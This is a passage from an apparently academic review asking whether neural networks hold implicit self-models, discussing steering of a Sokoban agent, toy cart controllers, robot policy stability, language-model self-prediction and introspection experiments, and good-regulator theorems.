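The experimenters used the probes' weights to steer the agent onto a long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent also solved the level, so simple damage to the agent can't explain the successes. The table gives the success rates in all three layers, for the agent's own path and for the path it pushes a box along.

| Layer | Own path, trained probe | Own path, random probe | Box path, trained probe | Box path, random probe |
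|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the trained ones, and they worked surprisingly often. For the agent's own path, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points, so some random vectors must have done much better than others. This is probably because these levels offer only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from the short one may send it along the long one. Consistent with this, the success rate for the agent's own path fell sharply when the intervention no longer marked the short route as "never". The trained vectors are still far more reliable, but the box path in the third layer gives the clearest comparison.

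The added vectors don't come from another run, so they may put the network in an unnatural state. Success fell when Bush and colleagues scaled the vectors up too far, and they attribute the drop to this problem. At normal strength, there is some evidence that the network was using its ordinary planning process. They added an arrow only to the first square of the long route, yet in their examples the agent then planned the rest of it.

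Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried removing the plan from a separately trained network of the same design. They didn't need probes because they found that single channels of the hidden state (one number per square) represent moves in particular directions. When they erased what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

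Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action. Changing the channels for the agent's own planned movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 86.3% for the box channels. They explain that the agent's own path matters only when it isn't pushing a box, and they didn't restrict the test to those moments. The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that hold only the immediate next action. These channels are close to the output, where changing the action is easy, so the score is weak evidence of planning and even weaker evidence of a self-model.

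### A plan or a self-model?

Agent Approach Direction has much of what a self-model needs. It concerns what this particular agent will do, the agent uses it, and it can be wrong. The decoded paths often contain mistakes, most of which disappear in later steps.

When experimenters changed the planned path in the steering experiments, the agent followed the new one, so the altered variable turned out to be correct. An estimate of a motor works differently. If a robot is given a false estimate that its knee is weak, the knee doesn't weaken, and the robot makes a mistake. If setting a variable to a new value makes that value come true, the variable works like an instruction, or what Ward calls a directive state.

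According to *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), a language model's activations contain information about how it will behave later in its answer, and the features that carry this information differ from those that register behaviour it has already shown. The paper proposes steering models with the predictive features. To the extent that this works, these features help cause the behaviour they predict, so they may be closer to intentions than to forecasts.

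The Sokoban agent's planning seems to center on the boxes. When Bush and colleagues tested levels without the agent, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though these sometimes vanished later. The researchers suspect that the network plans the boxes' routes first and then adds its own movements where necessary. With only one agent on the board, it also doesn't need to mark those movements as its own.

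A better test for a self-model would be to change what the agent can do, for example by making the command "left" stop working. A network that represents its own abilities should then stop planning routes that require a step to the left, while one that represents only a route across the board may keep planning such steps and fail to carry them out. Bush and colleagues changed the boards but not the effects of the agent's actions. Their results are good evidence that the network represents and uses its future moves, which is better described as a plan than as a self-model.

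### A false value in the controllers

For the cart, the property is the motor's strength, which stays the same when the experimenter changes a controller's variable. Suppose the cart is at 4 with a motor of strength 1. B has g_est = 1 and C has k = 0.5, so both are about to command −2. The experimenter now sets g_est to 0.25 and k to 2, the values B and C would have with a motor of strength 0.25. The last row shows the improved C, which sets k according to the fraction of the distance that the last move covered.

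| Controller | Altered value | Next command | Path from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | g_est = 0.25 | −8 | −4, −2, −1 |
| C | k = 2 | −8 | −4, 12, −84 |
| Improved C | k = 2 | −8 | −4, −2, −1 |

A command of −8 would suit a motor of strength 0.25, where it would halve the distance to the target, but with the actual motor it sends the cart to −4. All three controllers therefore pass the test with R = 1. Removing the variable doesn't distinguish them either, because holding g_est at 1 or k at 0.5 turns each controller into A, which works with a normal motor but never adapts to a weak one.

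The controllers' responses to the mistake are more informative. B divides the cart's movement, −8, by the command, −8, and restores its estimate to 1. Because the distance hasn't shrunk, C doubles k to 4, which sends the cart to 12. It then doubles k again, although the evidence should have led it to lower k. A variable that represents the motor's strength should move back towards the true value when the results of the controller's actions contradict it.

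An experimenter has to check that the variable is responding to evidence and not just fading to a default. They can do this by repeating the test with a motor that really is weak. If the motor has strength 0.25 and the experimenter sets g_est to 1, B commands −2 from position 4, the cart moves by only 0.5, and g_est returns to 0.25. If g_est were just fading to its default of 1, it would have stayed at 1.

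The Sokoban agent makes similar corrections, though the evidence concerns changes to the board. In five examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the game had started, and each time the network planned a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. Their steering experiments can't show whether the network would have corrected a false plan, because the researchers marked the short route as "never" again at every step.

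Correcting the overshoot is evidence against the original C but not against the improved C. The improved C measures that its move covered twice the distance to the target, so it lowers k from 2 to 0.5 and recovers exactly as B does. To distinguish the improved C from B, the experimenter has to look for a second use of the variable.

B also uses g_est to predict how far a command of 1 would move the cart. Straight after the change, it predicts 0.25 instead of 1. Its command is four times too large and its prediction is four times too small, and we would expect both outputs from a controller whose motor had strength 0.25. An instruction to push harder would explain the command but not the prediction. The improved C makes the same error in its command, but it has no second output that could show a matching error.

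The Sokoban agent's planned path has more than one use as well. Without extra time, the agent solved none of 200 levels that had a corridor it could block. The experimenters changed only the agent's planned path, adding a step into the corridor at its entrance. This was highly successful in the second layer, with the agent pushing the box aside and solving the level. A variable for where the agent will walk therefore also affects how it moves boxes. In the third layer, changing the box's planned path worked much better than changing the agent's.

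The second use matters more than the form in which a variable stores its information. Suppose a designer added a stage to the improved C that computed 0.5/k and used the result to predict how far each command would move the cart. Setting k to 2 would then make both the command and the prediction wrong, and we would have as much reason to say that k represents the motor's strength as that g_est does. But if an observer does the division outside the controller, k remains a setting for how hard to push.

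## Check that the variable is about the network itself

B's g_est has done well in every test so far, but those tests varied only the motor. A sticky track would change g_est too. Suppose the motor has strength m and the track passes on a fraction s of each push, with s = 1 for a clean track and s = 0.5 for a sticky one. The cart then moves by m·s·u, and g_est converges to m·s.

| | Clean track | Sticky track |
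|---|---|---|
| Motor of strength 1 | g_est = 1 | g_est = 0.5 |
| Motor of strength 0.5 | g_est = 0.5 | g_est = 0.25 |

If a tester had varied the track instead of the motor, the same probes and patches would have seemed to show that B has a model of the track. If both vary and the four cases are equally likely, a value of 0.5 could mean either a weak motor or a sticky track, so even the best probe for a weak motor is right only 75% of the time.

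So a variable can be decodable and in use and still concern the surroundings, the task or agents in general. The remedy is to change the system while the world stays the same, and then to change the world while the system stays the same. If z(self, world) is the variable's value, the tester compares

Δ_self = |z(new self, old world) − z(old self, old world)| and

Δ_world = |z(old self, new world) − z(old self, old world)|.

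For a variable about the network's own body, Δ_self should be large and Δ_world close to zero. Both differences are 0.5 for g_est, because it represents how far a command moves this cart on this track.

B needs only that to choose a command. A controller that drove the same cart on many tracks could use separate estimates, because a weak motor would still affect the cart on the next track, but the stickiness of the previous track wouldn't.

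### The stable part of a robot's controller

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues look for a robot's "self" in whatever stays the same while its tasks change. They imagine throwing two people into a pool, one who has spent decades walking and running and one who has only done a single task. They expect the first to learn to swim much faster, because varied experience has separated that person's knowledge of their body from their knowledge of particular tasks.

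Their main experiment used a simulated four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. The policy had two hidden layers of 150 units each. It learned to walk, then to turn on the spot ("wiggle"), then to hop ("bob"), and went through this cycle 50 times. At each switch the experimenters changed the reward and carried over only the policy's weights. Control policies practised a single behaviour for the same number of phases.

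To compare policies, the experimenters ran them all on the same set of observations and recorded every unit's activations. For units i and j they computed

R_ij = cos(a_i, a_j),

where a_i is the list of unit i's activations. They linked two units if |R_ij| was at least 0.7 and treated each set of linked units as a group. They called the largest group in a layer the "self" and pooled everything else as the "task" part. Then they matched each unit with a counterpart in the next policy and scored how similar the two were, both in their activations and in which other units they were active with.

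In ten training runs with 916 switches between behaviours, the "self" changed an average of 16.9 percentage points less than the rest. It grew to about 80 units in the first layer and 30 in the second. In the policies that only walked, the largest group stayed small and, in the first layer, was hardly more stable than the rest. The experimenters also found the separation in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned tasks such as hammering and closing a window.

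Some of the gap may come from the method. Units in a large group have similar activations by definition, so each probably has many near-duplicates in the next policy and is easy to match. That would raise the score of any large group, whatever it represents, and lower the score of the controls, whose groups were small. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues had expected the controls to form one large group covering the whole network instead.

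They also tested whether the "self" units matter for learning. While the policy learned a new behaviour, they froze the incoming weights of either some "self" units or an equal number of "task" units. Across 594 matched pairs of runs, freezing "self" units gave better performance than freezing "task" units by a median of 1.6%, and this direction held in 92.7% of resamplings. In a second test, they reset units to new random values. Across 504 pairs, resetting "self" units gave worse performance than resetting "task" units by a median of 0.6%, and this direction held in 91.3% of resamplings. When they ranked the results within each type of switch, the share rose above 99% for both tests.

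These effects are small, and they are weak evidence of what the group represents. Freezing units that would hardly have changed anyway has little effect, so the freezing result partly repeats the finding that the group is stable. The damage result suggests that the group is useful, but a shared representation of almost anything the three behaviours require would also be useful.

### What else stayed the same

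Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a self because, they argue, the agent is the only thing all the tasks share. But the robot also did every task on the same flat floor, with the same gravity and friction. The experimenters kept the simulator's standard physics so that nobody could attribute the result to a finely tuned environment. A group of units that represented the floor would therefore have been just as stable as one that represented the legs.

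The rewards also overlapped. Those for wiggling and bobbing both penalized sideways drift and jerky movement, and the one for walking penalized rapidly changing torques, so a general habit of moving smoothly would also have lasted through all three tasks. The robot arm is somewhat better evidence because it handled different objects in different tasks, but its physics didn't change either.

Nobody decoded a property of the body from the stable group. This experiment made that impossible, because the legs were always the same length and a probe can only learn to predict a property that varies. The network may be adjusted to its legs as controller A's fraction of 0.5 is to a motor of strength 1. If so, its knowledge of the body is tacit, in Dennett's sense, and the network has no variable that could be wrong about the body.

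Changing the body and the ground separately would help to decide what the group represents. After the usual training, one copy of the policy would continue with the same body on new ground, perhaps a slippery floor with weaker gravity. Another copy would continue on the old ground with a new body that has longer legs and weaker motors. The two changes should initially reduce the policy's reward by about the same amount, because a more disruptive change would probably cause more reorganisation whatever the group represents.

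| What the stable group represents | New body, old ground | New ground, old body |
|---|---|---|
| The body | changes | stays stable |
| The ground | stays stable | changes |
| How this body moves on this ground | changes | changes |
| Something else, such as smooth movement | stays stable | stays stable |

Freezing would be more informative here than in the original experiment. If the group represents the body, freezing it should help the policy learn on new terrain but make learning harder with a new body.

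Even the result in the table's first row would not show whether the policy has a self-model or only weights that suit one body. To find a variable that can be wrong, the experimenter needs a single set of weights that can control many bodies, like Liu and colleagues' LocoFormer. The experimenter could lock the knee of a robot running LocoFormer on firm ground, then unlock it and put the robot's foot in deep mud. A candidate variable for the knee should respond to the lock and not to the mud, even though both restrict the leg's movement.

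### The model's knowledge or the question's difficulty

A variable that seems to track what a language model knows may instead track how easy the question is for models in general. An experimenter can separate the two by giving the same question to different models.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared two 12-billion-parameter models of identical design. Model 1 had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and Model 2 on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers then trained each model to estimate, from a trivia question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. The test set included 650 questions that only Model 1 answered correctly and 826 that only Model 2 did.

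| | Only Model 1 is right | Only Model 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1's average confidence | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model 2's average confidence | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that only it could answer. If confidence tracked only general difficulty, both models would have been more confident on the same questions. The difference is only about six points, so most of what determines their confidence seems to be common to both models.

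Even those six points might not come from a model's access to its own internals. Each model had trained on a record of its own right and wrong answers, and could have learned from it which topics it does well on. Another model could learn the same thing from the same record, so Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on both records. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, Model 2 predicted its own successes better than Model 1 predicted them (0.872 against 0.846). The two models predicted Model 1's successes equally well (0.863).

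The advantage is no clearer in larger models. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict which exam questions it would get right, and its predictions were correct 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained on the same record of Llama's answers, predicted Llama's results correctly 78.2% of the time. When the predictors could also see the answers they were judging, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject matter, so another model can judge a model's answers better than that model can without learning much about it.

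Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, think these comparisons can hide a real signal. They fitted linear probes to three models' hidden states on the same questions, using each model's states to predict whether each of the three would answer correctly. A model's own states had no clear advantage in predicting its success. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. So if Llama's states contain private information about Llama's success, a probe can also use it to predict Qwen's.

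On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own states predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's states did. The advantage appeared in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and it grew in the later layers, which would fit a signal from memory retrieval. There was no advantage in mathematics. The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret, because a probe that predicts Qwen's success from Llama's states may come to rely on signs of Llama's own success, which mislead it on the questions where the two models differ. But this could only happen if Llama's states contain something specific to Llama, so the result is still evidence for private signals.

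Another way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare two answers the same model gives to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. When two answers to the same question were compared, the hidden states still carried some information about correctness. But that information may be about the particular answer being generated rather than what the model knows.

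The closest equivalent of a body swap would be to take two copies of one model and train one of them on the answers to a few hundred obscure questions. The other would be trained on text that mentions the same people and places equally often but leaves out the answers, so that both copies were equally familiar with the names. A variable that tracks the model's own knowledge should then rise only in the copy that learned the answers, while one that tracks fame or familiarity should rise in both.

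### Predicting one's own answers

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. People can usually tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by what they say and do. Many researchers test for privileged access by checking whether a language model predicts itself better than a well-informed outsider does.

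In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. For comparison, they trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

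| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% even as it received more examples.

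Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any further training in self-prediction. This training changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts too. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

One objection is that a model may have this ability simply because it is the function it has to predict. Let f be the function from a prompt x to the model's answer, and let c be the operation of taking the answer's second character. The model can compute f(x) as it always does and then apply c, whereas an outsider has to approximate f from examples. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest this mechanism, which they call self-simulation. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged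 access, but they deny that it requires any representation of the model's own states.

Controller A could predict its own commands without having any estimate of its motor or of anything else about itself. Suppose a designer gives A a second output that runs A's rule to report what A would command at any given position. For position 6 it reports −0.5 × 6 = −3, and its reports are always right. If the designer changes the fraction from 0.5 to 0.25, the reports change at once, just as GPT-4o's predictions followed its new behaviour.

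The models' failures also point towards self-simulation. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of their response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. A network can't simulate a whole review while computing one word of its reply, but a stored description of its habits wouldn't have that limit. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would give up an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

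Privileged access isn't necessary for a self-model either. B computes g_est from positions and commands that an observer could also record, so the observer could estimate it equally well. B would only tie with the observer, even though it has the best claim of the three controllers to a model of how its commands work. Comparing a network with an outside observer helps show where the network's information comes from, but it doesn't settle whether any variable represents the network.

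Even as a test of privileged access, Binder and colleagues' comparison has a weakness. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, and a model is always more similar to itself than to any other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this similarity in 21 open models. They measured a model's preference between two sentences in two ways. One was the difference in the probabilities it assigned to them,

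log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

and the other was its answer to a question such as which sentence is better English. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from different random starting weights.

Song and colleagues found that the correlation between models' answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After accounting for similarity between models, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. The result was the same when the models chose between possible next words, including in nonsense text, where there is no correct continuation that would lead all models to the same choice.

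This is compatible with what Binder and colleagues found. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. The Llama experiment didn't test a near-twin of Llama. If self-simulation is the mechanism, a near-twin should predict Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama does, because it computes almost the same function.

Results since then have been mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model did no better on itself than the other did after the same training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour. Their predictions correlated with their later behaviour at 0.19, while those of an outside model with the same record reached 0.28. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*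 (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports privileged access in leading models, though it does not carry over easily between tasks. A model that explains its answer by recomputing it would also have an advantage over other models, so the positive results are still open to the objection that the model is predicting the same function it runs.

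Researchers also disagree about how much the outsider may do. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" notion that requires only that a self-report draw on the model's internal activity at the time. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require the self-report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to infer their temperature, the setting that controls how random their choice of words is, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. If the outsider may run a copy of the model, the stricter standard is very hard to meet for self-prediction, because anyone can run Llama on the prompt and read the second character.

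### Concepts planted in the activations

The right answer to a question can depend on a network's activations without the question being about the network. In some earlier work, researchers sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's hidden states, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to classify new ones. Singh and colleagues found that probes with access only to the input, before the network had processed it, did at least as well as the model. When they replaced the classes with ones based on an arbitrary direction in the hidden state, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common class. The original classes had probably reflected the sentences' meaning, which any reader could get from the text.

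*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the activations but not the text. Lindsey recorded the activations of Claude models in response to requests such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during a different conversation. There, he told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the injected concept and then named the concept correctly.

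With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Models could also name a concept injected while they read a sentence and still copy the sentence correctly. Lindsey also tested whether models disown words that someone else put into their previous answer.

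An outsider who sees only the text couldn't do this, so some kind of self-knowledge seems to be involved. But these trials cover only half of the remedy, since they change the network and never the world. Singh and colleagues added the other half by leaving the activations alone and telling the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Two open models that had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these prompts as injections too.

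The models' answers were arguably defensible, because such a prompt does change their activations and "injected thought" was their only way to report anything odd. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The variable behind these reports seems to track whether something is unusual, regardless of whether the cause is in the network or the text. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, which may behave differently.

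The reports also seem to contain little about what the researchers injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. When it named a wrong one, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. If detecting an injection gave the model access to the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

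Lederman and Mahowald also injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as when they asked about Qwen itself, so an injection at those layers seems to encourage a yes to any question of this kind. At other layers, Qwen said yes clearly more often about itself, and Lederman and Mahowald used those layers for their later experiments. Even there, at one setting, an injection led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and to agree 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so some of the effect remains after these controls.

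The newest of these studies, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), tested how hard the task is. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter model nine short sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A linear probe of its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the probe scored 98.3% while the model's own answers were at chance. Before any training, when the weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels.

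The trace of an alteration therefore comes partly from how such networks pass information along, and training didn't have to create it. The model later learned to turn the trace into an answer. That answer is correct and concerns the model's own activations, but Rubin and colleagues caution that success on a trace this easy to read may not extend to other internal processes. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the alteration at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the first layer.

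Planted concepts are also unnatural, so a mechanism that detects them might play no part in ordinary operation. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) offers some evidence against this. In models trained to report simple internal signals, some of the components that detect planted changes also help report signals that arise naturally. The paper leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access.

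Lindsey's strictest criterion for introspection is that the report come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread", and not directly from the state itself. He says his experiments give only indirect evidence of this. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that would detect injections without such a representation. It would print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule would only check a threshold, as a thermostat does, so it would barely count as a self-model.

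As with B, the evidence would be stronger if the model also used the variable for something other than the report. Suppose injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to recommend a bakery when someone asks where to eat. A model that represents the concept as planted could report this and also discount the concept, recommending what it would have recommended without the injection. Blocking the variable behind the report should then make the bakery recommendation more likely again. The same variable should be inactive when the user has actually asked about bread.

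## Make sure the claim could fail

Nearly every test so far came with reasons why a negative result might not count. Sometimes a robot needs more time to adapt, a probe is too simple for the way the network stores the information, or an intervention misses a second copy of the variable.

The claim that a network has an implicit self-model becomes unfalsifiable if someone can use all of these reasons, for any network, after seeing the results. They can say that the ability is latent if behaviour doesn't change, that the representation is distributed if probes find nothing, and that there is redundancy if interventions have no effect. Good results then don't support the claim either, because bad ones wouldn't have counted against it.

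### What each excuse predicts

An excuse is acceptable if it leads to a new prediction that could turn out wrong. If someone defends the claim by saying the ability is latent, they should be able to name a condition under which it would appear, such as having ten more seconds or an earlier attempt in memory. If they say the information is distributed, a larger probe should be able to read it, and read it better from the trained network than from an untrained one of the same design.

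Redundancy has an exact test, which *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* uses. Let c(i) be the size of the change in behaviour when an experimenter disables component i, and c(i, j) the change when they disable i and j together. Then

J = c(i, j) − c(i) − c(j)

is large and positive if either component can stand in for the other. Suppose B keeps a spare copy of g_est, reads it if the main copy is gone, and falls back on 1 if both are. With the cart at 4 and a motor of strength 0.25, B commands −8. Erasing either copy changes nothing, but erasing both changes the command to −2, so J = 6 − 0 − 0 = 6.

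Anyone who blames redundancy therefore has to say where the backup is. "Somewhere in the network" is not enough, because the 3,072 activations of the blind navigation agents form about 4.7 million pairs, and even if tests ruled out every pair, someone could still claim that the backup is in a group of three.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Researchers can stop making excuses, but a more awkward problem is that some theorems seem to guarantee the answer "yes" before anyone runs an experiment. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

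In their setup, events in a system and the responses of a regulator jointly determine an outcome. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, the hunter responds, and the shot hits or misses. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same.

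They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. If a regulator's responses to an event led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring whichever was already more common, so it wouldn't be optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the responses to a given event lead to the same outcome, and the simplest one uses only one of those responses. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's events, and the theorem uses "model" to mean only this function.

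The cart example shows how little that is. Suppose the motor has strength 1, the cart starts at 4 or 8 with equal probability, and the controller gets one move. The rule u = −x always takes the cart to 0, and the rule u = 3 − x always takes it to 3, so H(Z) = 0 for both. By this standard, the second rule regulates perfectly even though it never reaches the target. Both rules count as "models" of the cart because their commands are functions of its position, although neither rule has a memory or an estimate of anything.

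The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite its title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. They also concede that "model" has so many definitions that it might seem possible to make almost any assertion true by adjusting them, though they thought their own case was special enough to avoid this problem.

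Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that a regulator can count as a model in a trivial sense. In one example, a golfer putts on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of anything, so the putter counts as a model of where the hole is. Thobani points out that psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited a theorem that uses this weak sense of "model" as proof that good control requires an internal model, often with a much richer kind of model in mind.

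Control theorists later proved stronger versions, known as the internal model principle. In the version Thobani discusses, different states of the environment must correspond to different states of the controller, and the controller's states must follow one another by a fixed rule. His counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, where it stays. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which can serve as a clock. The rock's location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and the clock shows how many waves have come since, so together they determine the height of the current wave. If we group the rock's states by the wave height they correspond to, the groups match the waves exactly. But the rock doesn't use this correspondence, and in general we could group the states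 this way only if we already knew what the waves were doing.

### A belief for every regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers every good regulator and uses a more interesting notion of model. Their agent has a set X of internal states. In state x it takes the action r(x), receives a sensor reading s, and moves to the state u(x, s). The environment has a set Y of states. When the agent takes action a in environment state y, the environment moves to a new state y′ and produces the reading s, where (y′, s) = e(y, a).

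An observer then chooses a good set G, which contains the combinations (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if we can find a set R of combinations that isn't empty, lies inside G, and always leads back into itself, so that a combination in R is followed by another in R. An agent and environment that start in R stay within bounds forever. The belief map is

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

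When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets the agent as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x.

Calling this a belief is reasonable because of how it changes. Suppose a person knew that the environment was in one of the states in ψ(x), took the action r(x), received the reading s, and worked out which states were still possible. Since R leads back into itself, all of those states are in ψ(u(x, s)), the belief that the observer attributes to the agent next. That belief can also include states that the person would have ruled out, so information can be lost. Since R lies inside G, the agent always "believes" that its goal is met. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way.

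To apply the theorem to the three controllers, we count the cart as within bounds if it is at most 8 from the target, and we allow the motor a strength of 1 or 0.5. For now, the cart and motor are part of the environment. Let R be the set of combinations that occur when each controller starts from its usual settings with the cart within bounds.

| Controller's state | What ψ says about the motor |
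|---|---|
| A, in any state | strength 1 or 0.5 |
| B, g_est = 1 | strength 1 or 0.5 |
| B, g_est = 0.5 | strength 0.5 |
| C, k = 0.5 | strength 1 or 0.5 |
| C, k = 1 | strength 0.5 |

B stores 1 both before it measures the motor and after it measures a strong one, so a stored 1 doesn't establish how strong the motor is. The map assigns B and C the same beliefs, including that the motor is weak, even though C never estimates anything.

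The observer can also get different beliefs by choosing a different R. A counts as certain that its motor is strong if R contains only cases with a strong motor, and as certain that it is weak if R contains only cases with a weak one. R could also include the cases where g_est = 0.5 or k = 1 but the motor is strong, since in those cases the next command takes the cart straight to the target. With those cases included, neither B nor C counts as having any belief about the motor.

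The observer can interpret even a failure by C as a belief. Suppose the motor can also have strength 0.25 and can be repaired. Some repairs cause C to drive the cart out of bounds. The observer must leave those cases out of R, and so interprets C as believing that no such repair is coming.

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem allows trivial models. They apply it to a doorstop, which has one state, no sensors and no choice of action. Its "belief" is the whole of R and never changes. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs narrow as the clues come in. They also say that the observer and the system both contribute to a model, so the model isn't a property of the system alone.

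### Why the theorem supplies no self-model

The theorem does not establish a self-model even for a system that regulates itself, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. It applies to such a system, because G can consist of every combination in which the agent's own state is healthy. But ψ(x) is by definition a set of environment states, so the animal's beliefs under the theorem are about its environment, such as the weather, and not about its body. Virgo and colleagues draw the same conclusion, that a good regulator of itself must have a model of its environment.

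The table includes beliefs about the motor only because we counted the motor as part of the environment. If we count the controller, motor and cart as the system, the environment is just the track, and the attributed beliefs can no longer be about the motor. Virgo and colleagues leave this choice of boundary, among others, to the observer. To establish that the system has a self-model, someone would have to show that one part of it has a variable about another part, which no theorem about regulation shows.

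### Any network, any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions can be just as permissive as the belief map, even though they test what a system's states do and the belief map only reads them.

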